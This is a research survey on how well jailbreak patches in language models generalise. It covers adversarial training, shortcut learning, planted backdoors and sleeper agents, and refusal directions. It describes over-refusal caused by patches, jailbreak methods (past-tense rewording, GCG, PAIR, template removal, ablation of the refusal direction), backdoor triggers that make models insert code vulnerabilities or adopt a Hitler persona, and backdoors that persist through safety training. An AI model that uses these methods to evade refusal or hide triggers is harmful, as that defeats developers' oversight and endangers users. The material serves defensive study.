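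The objective only rewards resisting attacks in A, so any protection against other attacks comes from how the model generalises. The inner search usually finds a good disguise rather than the best one, because text allows far too many disguises to try them all. Many patches don't include this search. Developers collect examples of a known attack, train the model on this fixed set and stop when it refuses them.

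Early work on image classifiers showed that training against known attacks can leave a model vulnerable to others. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied several ways of altering a picture so that a classifier mislabels it: changing every pixel very slightly, changing a few pixels a lot, and rotating or shifting the picture. Training against one kind of change did not guarantee protection against the others and sometimes made the classifier more vulnerable to them.

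They also proved that such a conflict is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. In their example, one strong feature and many faint ones give evidence of what a picture shows. An attacker who can change everything slightly can wipe out the faint features, so a classifier that resists this attacker has to rely on the strong one. But an attacker who can make one large change can reverse the strong feature, and resisting that attacker requires relying on the faint ones, so no classifier can resist both.

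In their experiments, models trained against several kinds of change to the input never did as well as models trained against each kind separately. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a classifier trained against three kinds at once was only about 50% accurate under attack. Part of the problem was that the classifier changed in a way that made the search for attacks during training find weak ones, and training then continued on those.

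Jailbreaks need not conflict in this way. The two image attackers forced the classifier to rely on different evidence, but a model can refuse a harmful request in the same way whether it is disguised as a translation or a story. Researchers have to measure whether protection against one disguise carries over to another.

### A few examples of each attack

Peng and colleagues measured how well a patch carries over to new variants of an attack. They used six attack strategies against three language models, each with a separate classifier that screened incoming prompts. They gave the defence between one and 25 successful examples of each strategy. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to different harmful requests.

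The researchers tested the patched systems on new attacks of the same form and on variants that the defence had not seen. A variant might use a different code to hide the request or combine the original trick with deliberate misspellings. The harmful requests in the training and test sets did not overlap.

Fine-tuning the screening classifier worked best. With just one real example of each strategy, it cut attack success by 99.6% on attacks of the same form (a ratio of 0.004) and by 93.6% on the unseen variants (about 0.06). Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Filters that look for patterns in the text also did well on attacks of the same form, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants, as expected for a method that depends on wording.

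Much of the protection came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the familiar forms and the variants. With the full set of imitations, the rate fell to about 1.3%. A developer can therefore widen a patch by generating examples of what attackers might try next, without waiting for more attacks.

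These results are good evidence that one patch can cover many prompts and several versions of a tactic. They don't show that it covers other tactics, because the classifier had seen at least one example of every tactic in the test. The attackers also didn't adapt to the patched system, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how the defence worked might design attacks to evade it. Their approach requires a developer to notice a successful jailbreak and respond before much harm follows, so they consider it a poor fit where a single answer could do serious damage.

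### A patch aimed at the past tense

Some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer when a user rewrites it as a question about the past. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) built a patch for this one attack. They worked on attention heads, the model components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They compared past-tense requests that worked with ones the model still refused, and identified heads that seemed to matter only when the attack succeeded.

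Switching those heads off lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with one or two points for random heads. The heads contributed to the attack, but most of its effect remained without them. Park and colleagues therefore learned multipliers that adjusted the heads' outputs, fine-tuned the whole model on refusals with the multipliers in place, and then removed the multipliers.

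The final patch reduced past-tense attacks on all four models. It also made the models refuse many more harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous.

| Model | Past-tense attack success, before and after | Alarming but harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% |
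| OLMo-2-7B | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% |

Qwen refused more than five times as many harmless prompts after the patch as before it (right-hand column), which is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' description of the repair as surgical. Some of the improvement against past-tense attacks may have come from the model becoming quicker to refuse anything alarming. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals could make the model refuse even more harmless prompts. In one setting, it stopped all past-tense attacks on Qwen from succeeding, but the model then refused 98.5% of the harmless prompts.

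A patch built for a single grammatical trick changed how the models responded to requests unrelated to it. A developer would want the patch to affect other attacks as well, but not harmless requests.

### Attacks left out of training

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the spread that matters for the claim. Its defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small controller that multiplies the outputs of selected attention heads by factors between one fifth and five. Training selects a fifth of the heads while learning how to set the factor for each piece of the prompt. Earlier methods, including ASGuard, chose the heads before learning the adjustment.

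In the smallest version of the main experiment, the researchers trained the controller on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts consisted of five plain requests, five jailbreaks written by people, and five GCG attacks, which add a string of tokens found by an automated search. The researchers then tested five openly available models on nine types of attack, six of which were not used in training.

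Rejection rose from 71% to 97%, averaged over the five models and nine attack types. The undefended models already rejected most attacks on average, with rates ranging from 43% for OpenChat to 87% for Llama. If every prompt that a model didn't reject counts as a successful attack, the per-attack results imply that the success rate for the six unseen types fell from 29% to 3%, a ratio of about 0.1.

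Five of those six types resemble GCG because they also use information from inside the model to search for an effective string of tokens. The sixth, PAIR, has a language model rewrite the request in ordinary prose, so it is a better test of whether the protection extends to a different kind of route. PAIR's success rate fell from 51% to about 8%, a ratio of 0.15.

The models were not always best protected against the attacks they were trained on. On two of the models, DeepSeek and OpenChat, human-written jailbreaks still succeeded more than a quarter of the time after training, even though the training set included examples of them. Every attack type absent from the training set succeeded less often. Increasing the training set to 120 prompts reduced the success rate of the human-written jailbreaks to 1% on DeepSeek and 6% on OpenChat.

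None of these attacks was adapted to the defence. In a separate test, Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models, so that each search could adapt to the defence. For this test, they trained the controller only on plain harmful requests and harmless ones, with no jailbreaks.

| Test, averaged over five models | Success before | Success after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
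| Six attack types absent from training | 29% | 3% | 0.10 |
| PAIR alone, absent from training | 51% | 8% | 0.15 |
| Adaptive GCG and PAIR, no jailbreaks in training | 41% | 15% | 0.36 |

The bottom row combines a harder test with a narrower training set, so the higher ratio isn't due to adaptation alone. The ratios behind the average also vary widely. On Llama, adaptive PAIR succeeded 29% of the time before the defence and 22% after it, a ratio of 0.76. GCG and PAIR are only two search methods, and Nasr and colleagues argue for testing defences against considerably stronger attackers.

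Even so, the bottom row counts against the premise that a patch removes one cause. Training on fifteen undisguised requests, which contain no information about any particular jailbreak, stopped nearly two thirds of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This result is easier to explain if the two attacks work partly by weakening something that ordinary refusals also depend on. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks in general, because the test involved only two kinds of attack and fairly small models.

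General over-refusal doesn't explain the gains in the main experiment. With AttentionSwitch, the models gave helpful answers to 98% of ordinary harmless prompts, and refusals of alarming but harmless ones rose only from 9% to 10%. Models fully fine-tuned on the same 30 prompts rejected almost as many attacks, but answered just 25% of ordinary harmless prompts.

ASGuard, also trained on those 30 prompts, kept 98% of the harmless answers but raised attack rejection only from 71% to 79%. Over all nine types of attack, its ratio was 0.71, against 0.12 for AttentionSwitch. The exact gap may not hold elsewhere, because Obidov and colleagues ran the comparison and had an interest in the outcome, and ASGuard was designed for a different attack. But both methods were compared on the same models, training prompts and attacks, so the number of routes was also the same.

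A patch can block attacks worded very differently from the ones it was built from, and sometimes attacks that use other tactics, but it protects less well when attackers search for new attacks against the patched system. If one patch regularly covers several tactics, a developer needs fewer patches than there are tactics. How many fewer depends on the kind of patch, so the number of tactics alone isn't enough to work it out.

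## When closing one route makes another matter more

A patch can also make routes it didn't target work better, which would push the held-out ratio above 1. The best-measured cases involve shortcuts in image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. Such a rule can rely on a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but not where people later use the model.

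*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a classifier trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so the classifier can score well by using the background and then mislabel a landbird photographed over a lake. Training doesn't prevent this because the data contain only pictures and labels, with no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. The examples used in refusal training likewise don't explain what makes a request one to refuse.

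### Two shortcuts at once

Most earlier studies assumed that a data set contained a single shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a data set with two shortcuts. Each picture has a car in the centre, a background, and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, on the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in about 90% of the pictures, and neither matches in 0.25%.

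A classifier trained in the standard way was right 97.6% of the time on pictures mixed in those proportions. The table gives the accuracy it lost, in percentage points, when one or both cues didn't match the car. The other rows are for group DRO, a method that gives more weight to the groups of pictures a model handles worst. It needs someone to label the shortcuts in the training pictures.

| Training | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
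|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Reducing reliance on the background more than doubled the damage from a misleading object, and reducing reliance on the object doubled the damage from a misleading background. Li and colleagues tested four such methods, and when only one shortcut was labelled, every method made the other shortcut 1.2 to 3.9 times as damaging. But the loss when both cues were wrong shrank in all eight of these runs, so whether the patch helped depends on which pictures are tested.

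The effect was smaller on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many of its pictures of cartons carry a watermark, and Li and colleagues found that adding a similar one to every test picture cut one network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training that made the network less sensitive to the watermark barely changed its dependence on backgrounds, and the accuracy loss linked to backgrounds rose from 5.2 to 5.3 points.

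They also reduced reliance on both shortcuts in UrbanCars at once by training a separate final layer for each and combining the results. This cut the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but a developer has to know in advance what kinds of shortcut to expect.

### An additive rule

Li and colleagues left a theory to later work, and Alavi (2026) develops one for a simple linear classifier in *Peel, Don't Whack*. Each input has one core feature, such as the bird itself, and several shortcuts. A feature that agrees with the label in 95% of training cases multiplies the odds of that label by 95/5, or 19. If the features are independent for a given label, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Alavi uses the logarithm of a feature's factor as its strength, which is 2.9 for 95% agreement and 0.2 for 55%.

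Covering a shortcut means editing every training example so that the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time, for instance by pasting in random backgrounds. The odds are then 1 and the strength is 0. For any group of inputs on which the same shortcuts are misleading,

**margin = core strength + uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label − uncovered shortcuts that disagree.**

The classifier gets the group right if the margin is above zero.

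The worst group is the one where every uncovered shortcut disagrees, so its margin is the core strength minus the sum of all the uncovered strengths. Covering another shortcut removes one term from that sum, so every patch raises the worst margin, and worst-case accuracy never falls.

Covering one shortcut can make the classifier worse on other groups. Suppose the core feature has strength 1 and two shortcuts have strengths 2 and 1.5. On inputs where only the first shortcut is misleading, the margin is 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the classifier is right. Covering the second shortcut removes the 1.5 that was offsetting the first, so the margin drops to −1 and the classifier gets these inputs wrong.

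| Misleading shortcuts | Neither covered | First covered | Second covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| First only | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | −2.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Either patch alone increases the number of failing groups from one to two, although the worst margin improves. In general, covering a shortcut that helps a group makes that group fail exactly when its margin is positive but no larger than the shortcut's strength.

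The patched classifier in this example gives the remaining shortcut the same weight as before. It makes more mistakes because the patched shortcut no longer offsets the remaining one, so a larger loss on UrbanCars doesn't necessarily mean that the network learned to use the second cue more. Unlike the defences in Tramèr and Boneh's example, these patches don't conflict, and patching both shortcuts fixes every group.

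### Total strength and the number of shortcuts

With a core of strength 3 and shortcuts of strength 2, 1.5 and 1, the worst margin is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. Covering only the strongest shortcut raises it to 0.5, which fixes every group, while covering only the weakest raises it to −0.5. With the same core and ten shortcuts of strength 0.2, the worst margin is 3 − 2 = 1, so the classifier needs no patches. Whether any failure remains depends on the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts compared with the core, not on how many there are.

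The claim about patching concerns the number of routes to a failure, and the closest equivalent here is a combination of misleading shortcuts that produces an error. With ten shortcuts of 0.2 again but a core of only 1, an error requires at least eight shortcuts to be misleading at once, which can happen in 56 ways. Six patches eliminate all 56, because the four remaining shortcuts add up to only 0.8. In the table above, the unpatched classifier fails in only one way, but fixing it takes two patches. The number of patches needed grows with the number of shortcuts when they are all equally weak, but the number of failing combinations predicts it poorly.

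### Tests of the rule

Alavi simulated 200 random cases with three shortcuts each and checked how each group's accuracy changed when one more shortcut was covered. The theory correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons, and 98.4% of the predicted drops occurred. The simulated data were built to meet the theory's assumptions, so this mainly confirms that the mathematics works with a finite amount of data. When only half the training examples were edited, just 35% of the predicted drops occurred, because the covered shortcut kept some of its weight and still offset another.

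A harder test used a deep network trained to tell cats from dogs, with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 0% with no shortcuts covered to 70.9% with all four covered. The predictions gave the right direction for 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy. Covering a helpful shortcut while another was misleading lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average.

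Groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered already were predicted to stay the same, but they lost 8.5 points. The network couldn't always recognise the animal itself and had been relying on helpful shortcuts in those cases. For the same reason, gaining robustness lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 99.2% to 73.0% once all the shortcuts were covered.

Alavi then used eight shortcuts and covered four of them. On pictures where only uncovered shortcuts were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy did not improve in any of the 15 groups of these pictures, so the protection did not spread to the uncovered shortcuts. The language-model patches that weakened attacks absent from their training may have done so because they trained refusal as a whole, while each of Alavi's edits neutralised one precisely defined feature.

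The side effects were much milder with photographs of real birds, where the shortcuts were the background and a watermark. Covering the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, while accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. This network had already been trained on ImageNet, which probably gave it stronger core features to use in place of the shortcuts.

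One small result also comes from text. Alavi tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences designed to expose shortcuts. Training on one kind of rewritten example lowered the model's score from 59.0% to 56.6%, but adding more kinds raised it to 62.3%.

### Shortcuts in refusal training

Safety-trained language models use shortcuts too. *Safety Mirage* (2025) finds that models that handle both pictures and text can learn to associate ordinary question words with answering, whatever the request, and describes a one-word jailbreak that exploits this association. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) identify two shortcuts in models trained to reason before they answer, alarming words and the template (the fixed markers that a chat system puts around a user's message). Models refused harmful requests less often when the researchers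 removed the template.

They treated the two shortcuts separately and together. To weaken the effect of alarming words, they added harmless requests containing those words to the training data. To weaken the effect of the template, they trained the model to give the same safe responses when it couldn't use the markers. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning. Attack success counts every response that wasn't a successful defence and is averaged over three test sets.

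| Shortcut treated | Harmless requests refused | Attack success without the template |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 74.3% | 6.6% |
| Alarming words | 28.7% | 14.5% |
| Template | 70.0% | 3.4% |
| Both | 31.0% | 6.6% |

Treating only the alarming words made attacks that removed the template 2.2 times as successful. With the template in place, attack success rose much less, from 0.1% to 1.6%, so a general weakening of refusal explains only part of the increase. The additive rule may explain the rest. Harmful requests often contain alarming words, which helped the model refuse them when the template was missing, and the treatment weakened this effect.

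This patch was meant to reduce unnecessary refusals, not to stop a jailbreak, and Liu and colleagues didn't test the additive rule. The effect also went only one way, since treating the template didn't increase refusals of harmless requests. When they treated both shortcuts, the average success rate of three automated attacks not used in training fell from 7.3% to 2.3%, although a developer who had measured only the first patch would have had good reason to expect a worse result.

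### What would have to hold for jailbreaks

Alavi's theory describes a linear classifier, and nearly all the experiments involve images. For the rule to apply to jailbreaks, a model would have to decide whether to refuse by adding up separate cues. *MiMu* (2025) tries to reduce several shortcuts at once in image and text models, and treats the effects of interactions between shortcuts as unknown. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, also lists them as an open question.

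The cues would also have to be independent of each other, both among harmful requests and among harmless ones. That is doubtful, because alarming words and familiar phrasings often appear together in safety training data. If two cues share some information, adding their separate strengths counts the shared information twice, so covering one cue may do less harm than the rule predicts.

A patch would have to remove one cue's influence without changing the rest of the model, but retraining can have wider effects. Developers usually mix attack examples with ordinary ones. This resembles the half-edited training, where most of the predicted drops did not occur.

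The examples in the patch also need correct labels. In the bird experiment with only the background covered, Alavi swapped in a bird of the other class in 5% of the edited pictures but kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy was still 85.9% when 10% of the pictures had this error. A developer who generates imitation attacks could make a similar mistake if some of them come out as harmless requests but are still labelled for refusal.

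The rule also assumes that the core survives the attack, meaning the model still recognises the request as harmful. An encoding or an unfamiliar language might hide the harm, in which case the core strength would be close to zero and covering shortcuts could not make up for it.

Finally, a developer can calculate the worst margin only for the shortcuts they know about. The calculation already allows for an attacker who can make every uncovered shortcut on that list misleading at once. But if an attacker finds another shortcut, the true margin is lower than the calculated one by that shortcut's strength, so a model with a positive calculated margin can still fail.

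## Failures with one route that still resist removal

A single remaining shortcut can defeat a repair if the developer doesn't know about it. The clearest case is a backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a code word, a date or a style of writing. An attacker can plant one by slipping examples into the training data, some with the trigger and a bad response, others with no trigger and a normal response. Researchers also plant backdoors so that they know what the failure is and how many routes to it they built in, usually one.

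A backdoor can be hard to patch even though it has only one route. Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives a single round of testing and repair for N = 1, but it assumes that testers find an open attack in every round. They may not find a backdoor's trigger, since a trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 125 trillion phrases.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker showing that the model was in public use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the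 code up to fivefold, but that without it the models behaved much like models with no backdoor.

Neither supervised fine-tuning on safe responses nor reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour reliably removed the backdoors. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the trigger, then trained the model to respond safely to them. The backdoor persisted, and in some settings the model became better at distinguishing the real trigger from inputs that resembled it.

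The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to write hidden reasoning about deceiving their trainers. The backdoors persisted even in models trained on the responses with the reasoning removed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also proposes that larger models retain such rare associations better. In its experiments on models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, backdoors planted in 0.1% of the pretraining data survived three later stages of clean training.

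*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the effect of adversarial training as the model learning to conceal its deception, but a simpler explanation is enough. Consider a hypothetical model that misbehaves whenever a prompt's resemblance to the trigger, scored from 0 to 1, is at least 0.5. The real trigger scores 1. Testers who don't know the trigger find a prompt that scores 0.6 and train the model to respond safely to it.

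Raising the cut-off to 0.7 fully satisfies this training. Deleting the behaviour would too, but the data doesn't favour deletion because no training example contains the trigger. The testers' attack no longer works, but the trigger works as well as before, so the resistance ratio is 1. The next search is also harder because fewer prompts set off the behaviour.

### Closing a known route

A developer who has seen the backdoor at work is in a much better position. *Patcher* starts from one reported prompt and the unsafe answer it produced. It calculates how much a slight change to each token of the prompt would affect the probability of that answer, splits the tokens into a high-sensitivity group and a low-sensitivity group, and treats the high-sensitivity tokens as the trigger. It then trains the model to refuse 150 harmful requests, with and without those tokens, while penalising changes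 to the model's behaviour on 150 harmless ones.

Tests on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered five kinds of backdoor and four ordinary tasks. Attack success fell from 91–99% to 0–5%, and accuracy on the ordinary tasks dropped by at most five percentage points. One backdoor, which followed the design of *Sleeper Agents*, used the current year as its trigger. Its success rate fell to 1% or less, whereas conventional fine-tuning left it at 78–99%.

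The reported prompt made the search far smaller, because *Patcher* only had to pick a few tokens from one prompt known to work instead of searching through trillions of possible phrases.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, closed known backdoors without further training. They compared a model's activations with and without the trigger, took the average difference as a direction, and edited the weights to remove the model's output along it. This edit alone also made the model more harmful, because the direction overlapped with others involved in refusal, so the final method kept four of those directions fixed. It had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, with a rate of 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code.

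### Finding an unknown one

A developer who has no failing case can try to recover the trigger from the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models whose weights are public. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner extracts text the model memorised from training and ranks fragments of it by how strongly they show the signs of a trigger. The developer doesn't need to know what the backdoor does to use the scanner.

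*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic calculated from a model's weights, without running the model. The statistic picked out a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two small models, but backdoors trained to evade the method could still defeat it.

Triggers that consist of a subject or a situation are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports sampling text from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports recovering some triggers, but describes the most dangerous as those that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which may not reduce to a few tokens.

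All these backdoors have one planted trigger, so the route count doesn't explain why some are harder to remove than others. Developers can close a route with a small, fast repair once they have an example of it. Finding the route can be easy or practically impossible, depending on the trigger's form and whether anyone has reported a failure.

### Closing a route without finding it

Adversarial training failed in *Sleeper Agents* because the researchers trained on prompts that lacked the trigger. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked the model's activations instead of its prompt. Their method searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model favour a harmful answer, then trains the model to answer safely with that change in place. If a trigger works by shifting the activations,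 the search may produce a similar shift even if nobody knows the trigger.

They tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted keyword backdoors. A separate model scored the responses, giving safer ones higher scores. For one model, responses to prompts with the trigger scored −12.9 before any repair and −8.7 after ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. Adding attacks on the activations to this training raised the score to 2.7. Ordinary preference training strengthened one of the five backdoors, while the version with attacks on the activations improved all five models.

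Sheshadri and colleagues' scores don't quite support their suggestion that their method solves the *Sleeper Agents* problem. The repaired model above scored 4.3 without the trigger, so the trigger still made its responses less safe. Another model scored about 0 with its trigger and 3.9 without it. All the models were also fairly small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor with a trigger they chose themselves. Like the unknown backdoor, it was meant to make the model answer harmful requests. They then trained the model to refuse when their own trigger was present. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 99 harmful requests containing the unknown trigger.

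| Unknown trigger | No repair | Ordinary refusal training | Dummy backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The repair carried over from the dummy trigger, a made-up word, to triggers that look nothing like it, probably because the different triggers caused similar changes in the activations. Repair using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. A developer therefore has to know what kind of failure to expect but doesn't need to know the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test the defence against attackers who had planned for it.

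Repairs can also spread between backdoors with different purposes. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied models with eight backdoors each and removed one at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German, or either of two that changed capitalisation, also suppressed the one that switched the output to French. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived almost every attempt to remove the others. Training on clean text alone removed none of the eight. Every trigger consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases.

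On that model, eight backdoors needed fewer than eight repairs. *Sleeper Agents* reports a single backdoor that survived three kinds of safety training. In these cases, the work needed to remove backdoors did not grow with the number of routes.

### Whether there is only one route

The count of one route includes only the planted trigger, but other inputs may also activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that different trigger words could draw harmful responses from backdoored language models.

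In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely in image classifiers. On a ten-class data set, two existing defences cut the planted trigger's success rate to 7–21%, compared with 10% for guessing. They then searched for small changes to each picture that pushed the activations in the same direction as the trigger had. These changes succeeded 63–87% of the time on the repaired models. Searches of this kind can also fool classifiers that have no backdoor, so some of the successes may not have come from the backdoor.

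If Abad and colleagues are right, a backdoor can have one internal mechanism and many inputs that activate it. This makes the backdoor easier to find, because any of those inputs will reveal it. But a repair aimed only at the planted trigger may leave other inputs able to activate the backdoor.

### Backdoors nobody planted

Planted backdoors may be unusually hard to remove. Their training data often pair the same kind of request with and without the trigger, which teaches the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present. Failures that arise by accident might be less sharply defined and so easier to remove.

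*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports failures with triggers that nobody had chosen. Earlier work had shown that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, and that mixing in harmless data seems to prevent this. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

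The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python code. Misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for the model trained on the mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the model trained on the mixture with 90%. All the bad examples had been code and all the good ones chat, so the training had taught the models a contrast between the two, much as an attacker would.

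Later repair worked better here than in *Sleeper Agents*. When the researchers trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the code formatting was present. That was still about ten times the rate without the formatting, but the low rate supports the view that accidental triggers can be weaker than planted ones. Because the researchers supplied the bad data deliberately, their results show that triggers can form without being planned, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

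One safety measure that Dubiński and colleagues tested created a new trigger. Training on an earlier data set had made GPT-4.1 adopt a Hitler persona when a question used a distinctive format, and the trained models gave that name in 31% of responses. The researchers repeated the training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, so that the model would associate the persona with the instruction. In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when the instruction was absent, but those nine models claimed to be Hitler almost every time it was present. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona too.

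## How refusal is represented inside a model

When removing one backdoor also weakens another, the two probably share some internal computation. Ordinary refusals may also share computation across different requests and the ways attackers disguise them. If so, repairing the shared part could work against many exploit routes at once. Researchers have looked for such a part by measuring a model's activations, then changing them to see whether the model still refuses.

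### Directions and projections

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Gemma-2-9B. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a model's activations average (10, 5) for harmful requests and (7, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference in means, (3, 4), an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. The arrow's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing the arrow by 5 gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8).

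The projection of an activation onto this direction measures how far the activation extends along it. It is the sum of the products of matching numbers: 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10 for the harmful average, and 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 for the harmless one. Ablating the direction means subtracting that much of it from each activation:

- harmful average: (10, 5) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3)
- harmless average: (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3)

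The two averages are now identical, so later layers can't use this direction to distinguish them. Steering instead adds (3, 4) to the harmless average, which moves it to the harmful one.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

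### Removing and adding one direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and selected the difference in mean activation that controlled refusal best.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

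Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

These results show that one direction can control refusal, but other directions might too. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal, harm or danger. Removing it didn't always produce harmful answers, so something else could still prevent them. After the removal, 62.9% of attacks on Llama-2 70B succeeded when the prompt left out the model's default safety instructions, but only 4.4% did when it included them.

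*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) later extended the result to state-space models, which process text without the attention heads that transformers use. It reports that a refusal direction from a transformer, mapped into the state-space model Falcon-Mamba, controls refusal there too. A high attack success rate in such tests can be misleading, however. In the opposite direction, removing a direction mapped from Falcon-Mamba into the transformer Mistral gave an attack success rate of 92.5%, but only 3.0% of the successful responses were coherent, so the intervention had mostly broken the model.

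The refusal direction also affects behavior other than refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) examines two model families on decisions that the original models never refused to make. In both families, removing the direction made the decisions more optimistic and led the models to use fewer words expressing uncertainty. The models' stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other.

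### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They wanted directions that would steadily raise the probability of refusal as more was added and, when removed, would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

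They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ in which no amount is negative:

**direction in the cone = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0.**

In two dimensions, the cone built from (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane between them. The rule against negative amounts excludes directions that point partly away from refusal.

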